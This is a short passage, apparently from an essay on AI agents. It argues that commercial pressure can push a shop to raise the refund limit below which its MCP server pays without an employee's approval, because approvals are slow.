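Even these builders face the commercial pressure that Gwern describes. MCP lets the shop's server request an employee's approval before it pays a refund, but it doesn't make the approval faster. If a competitor refunds its customers in one minute and the shop takes ten, the shop has a reason to raise its $50 limit.
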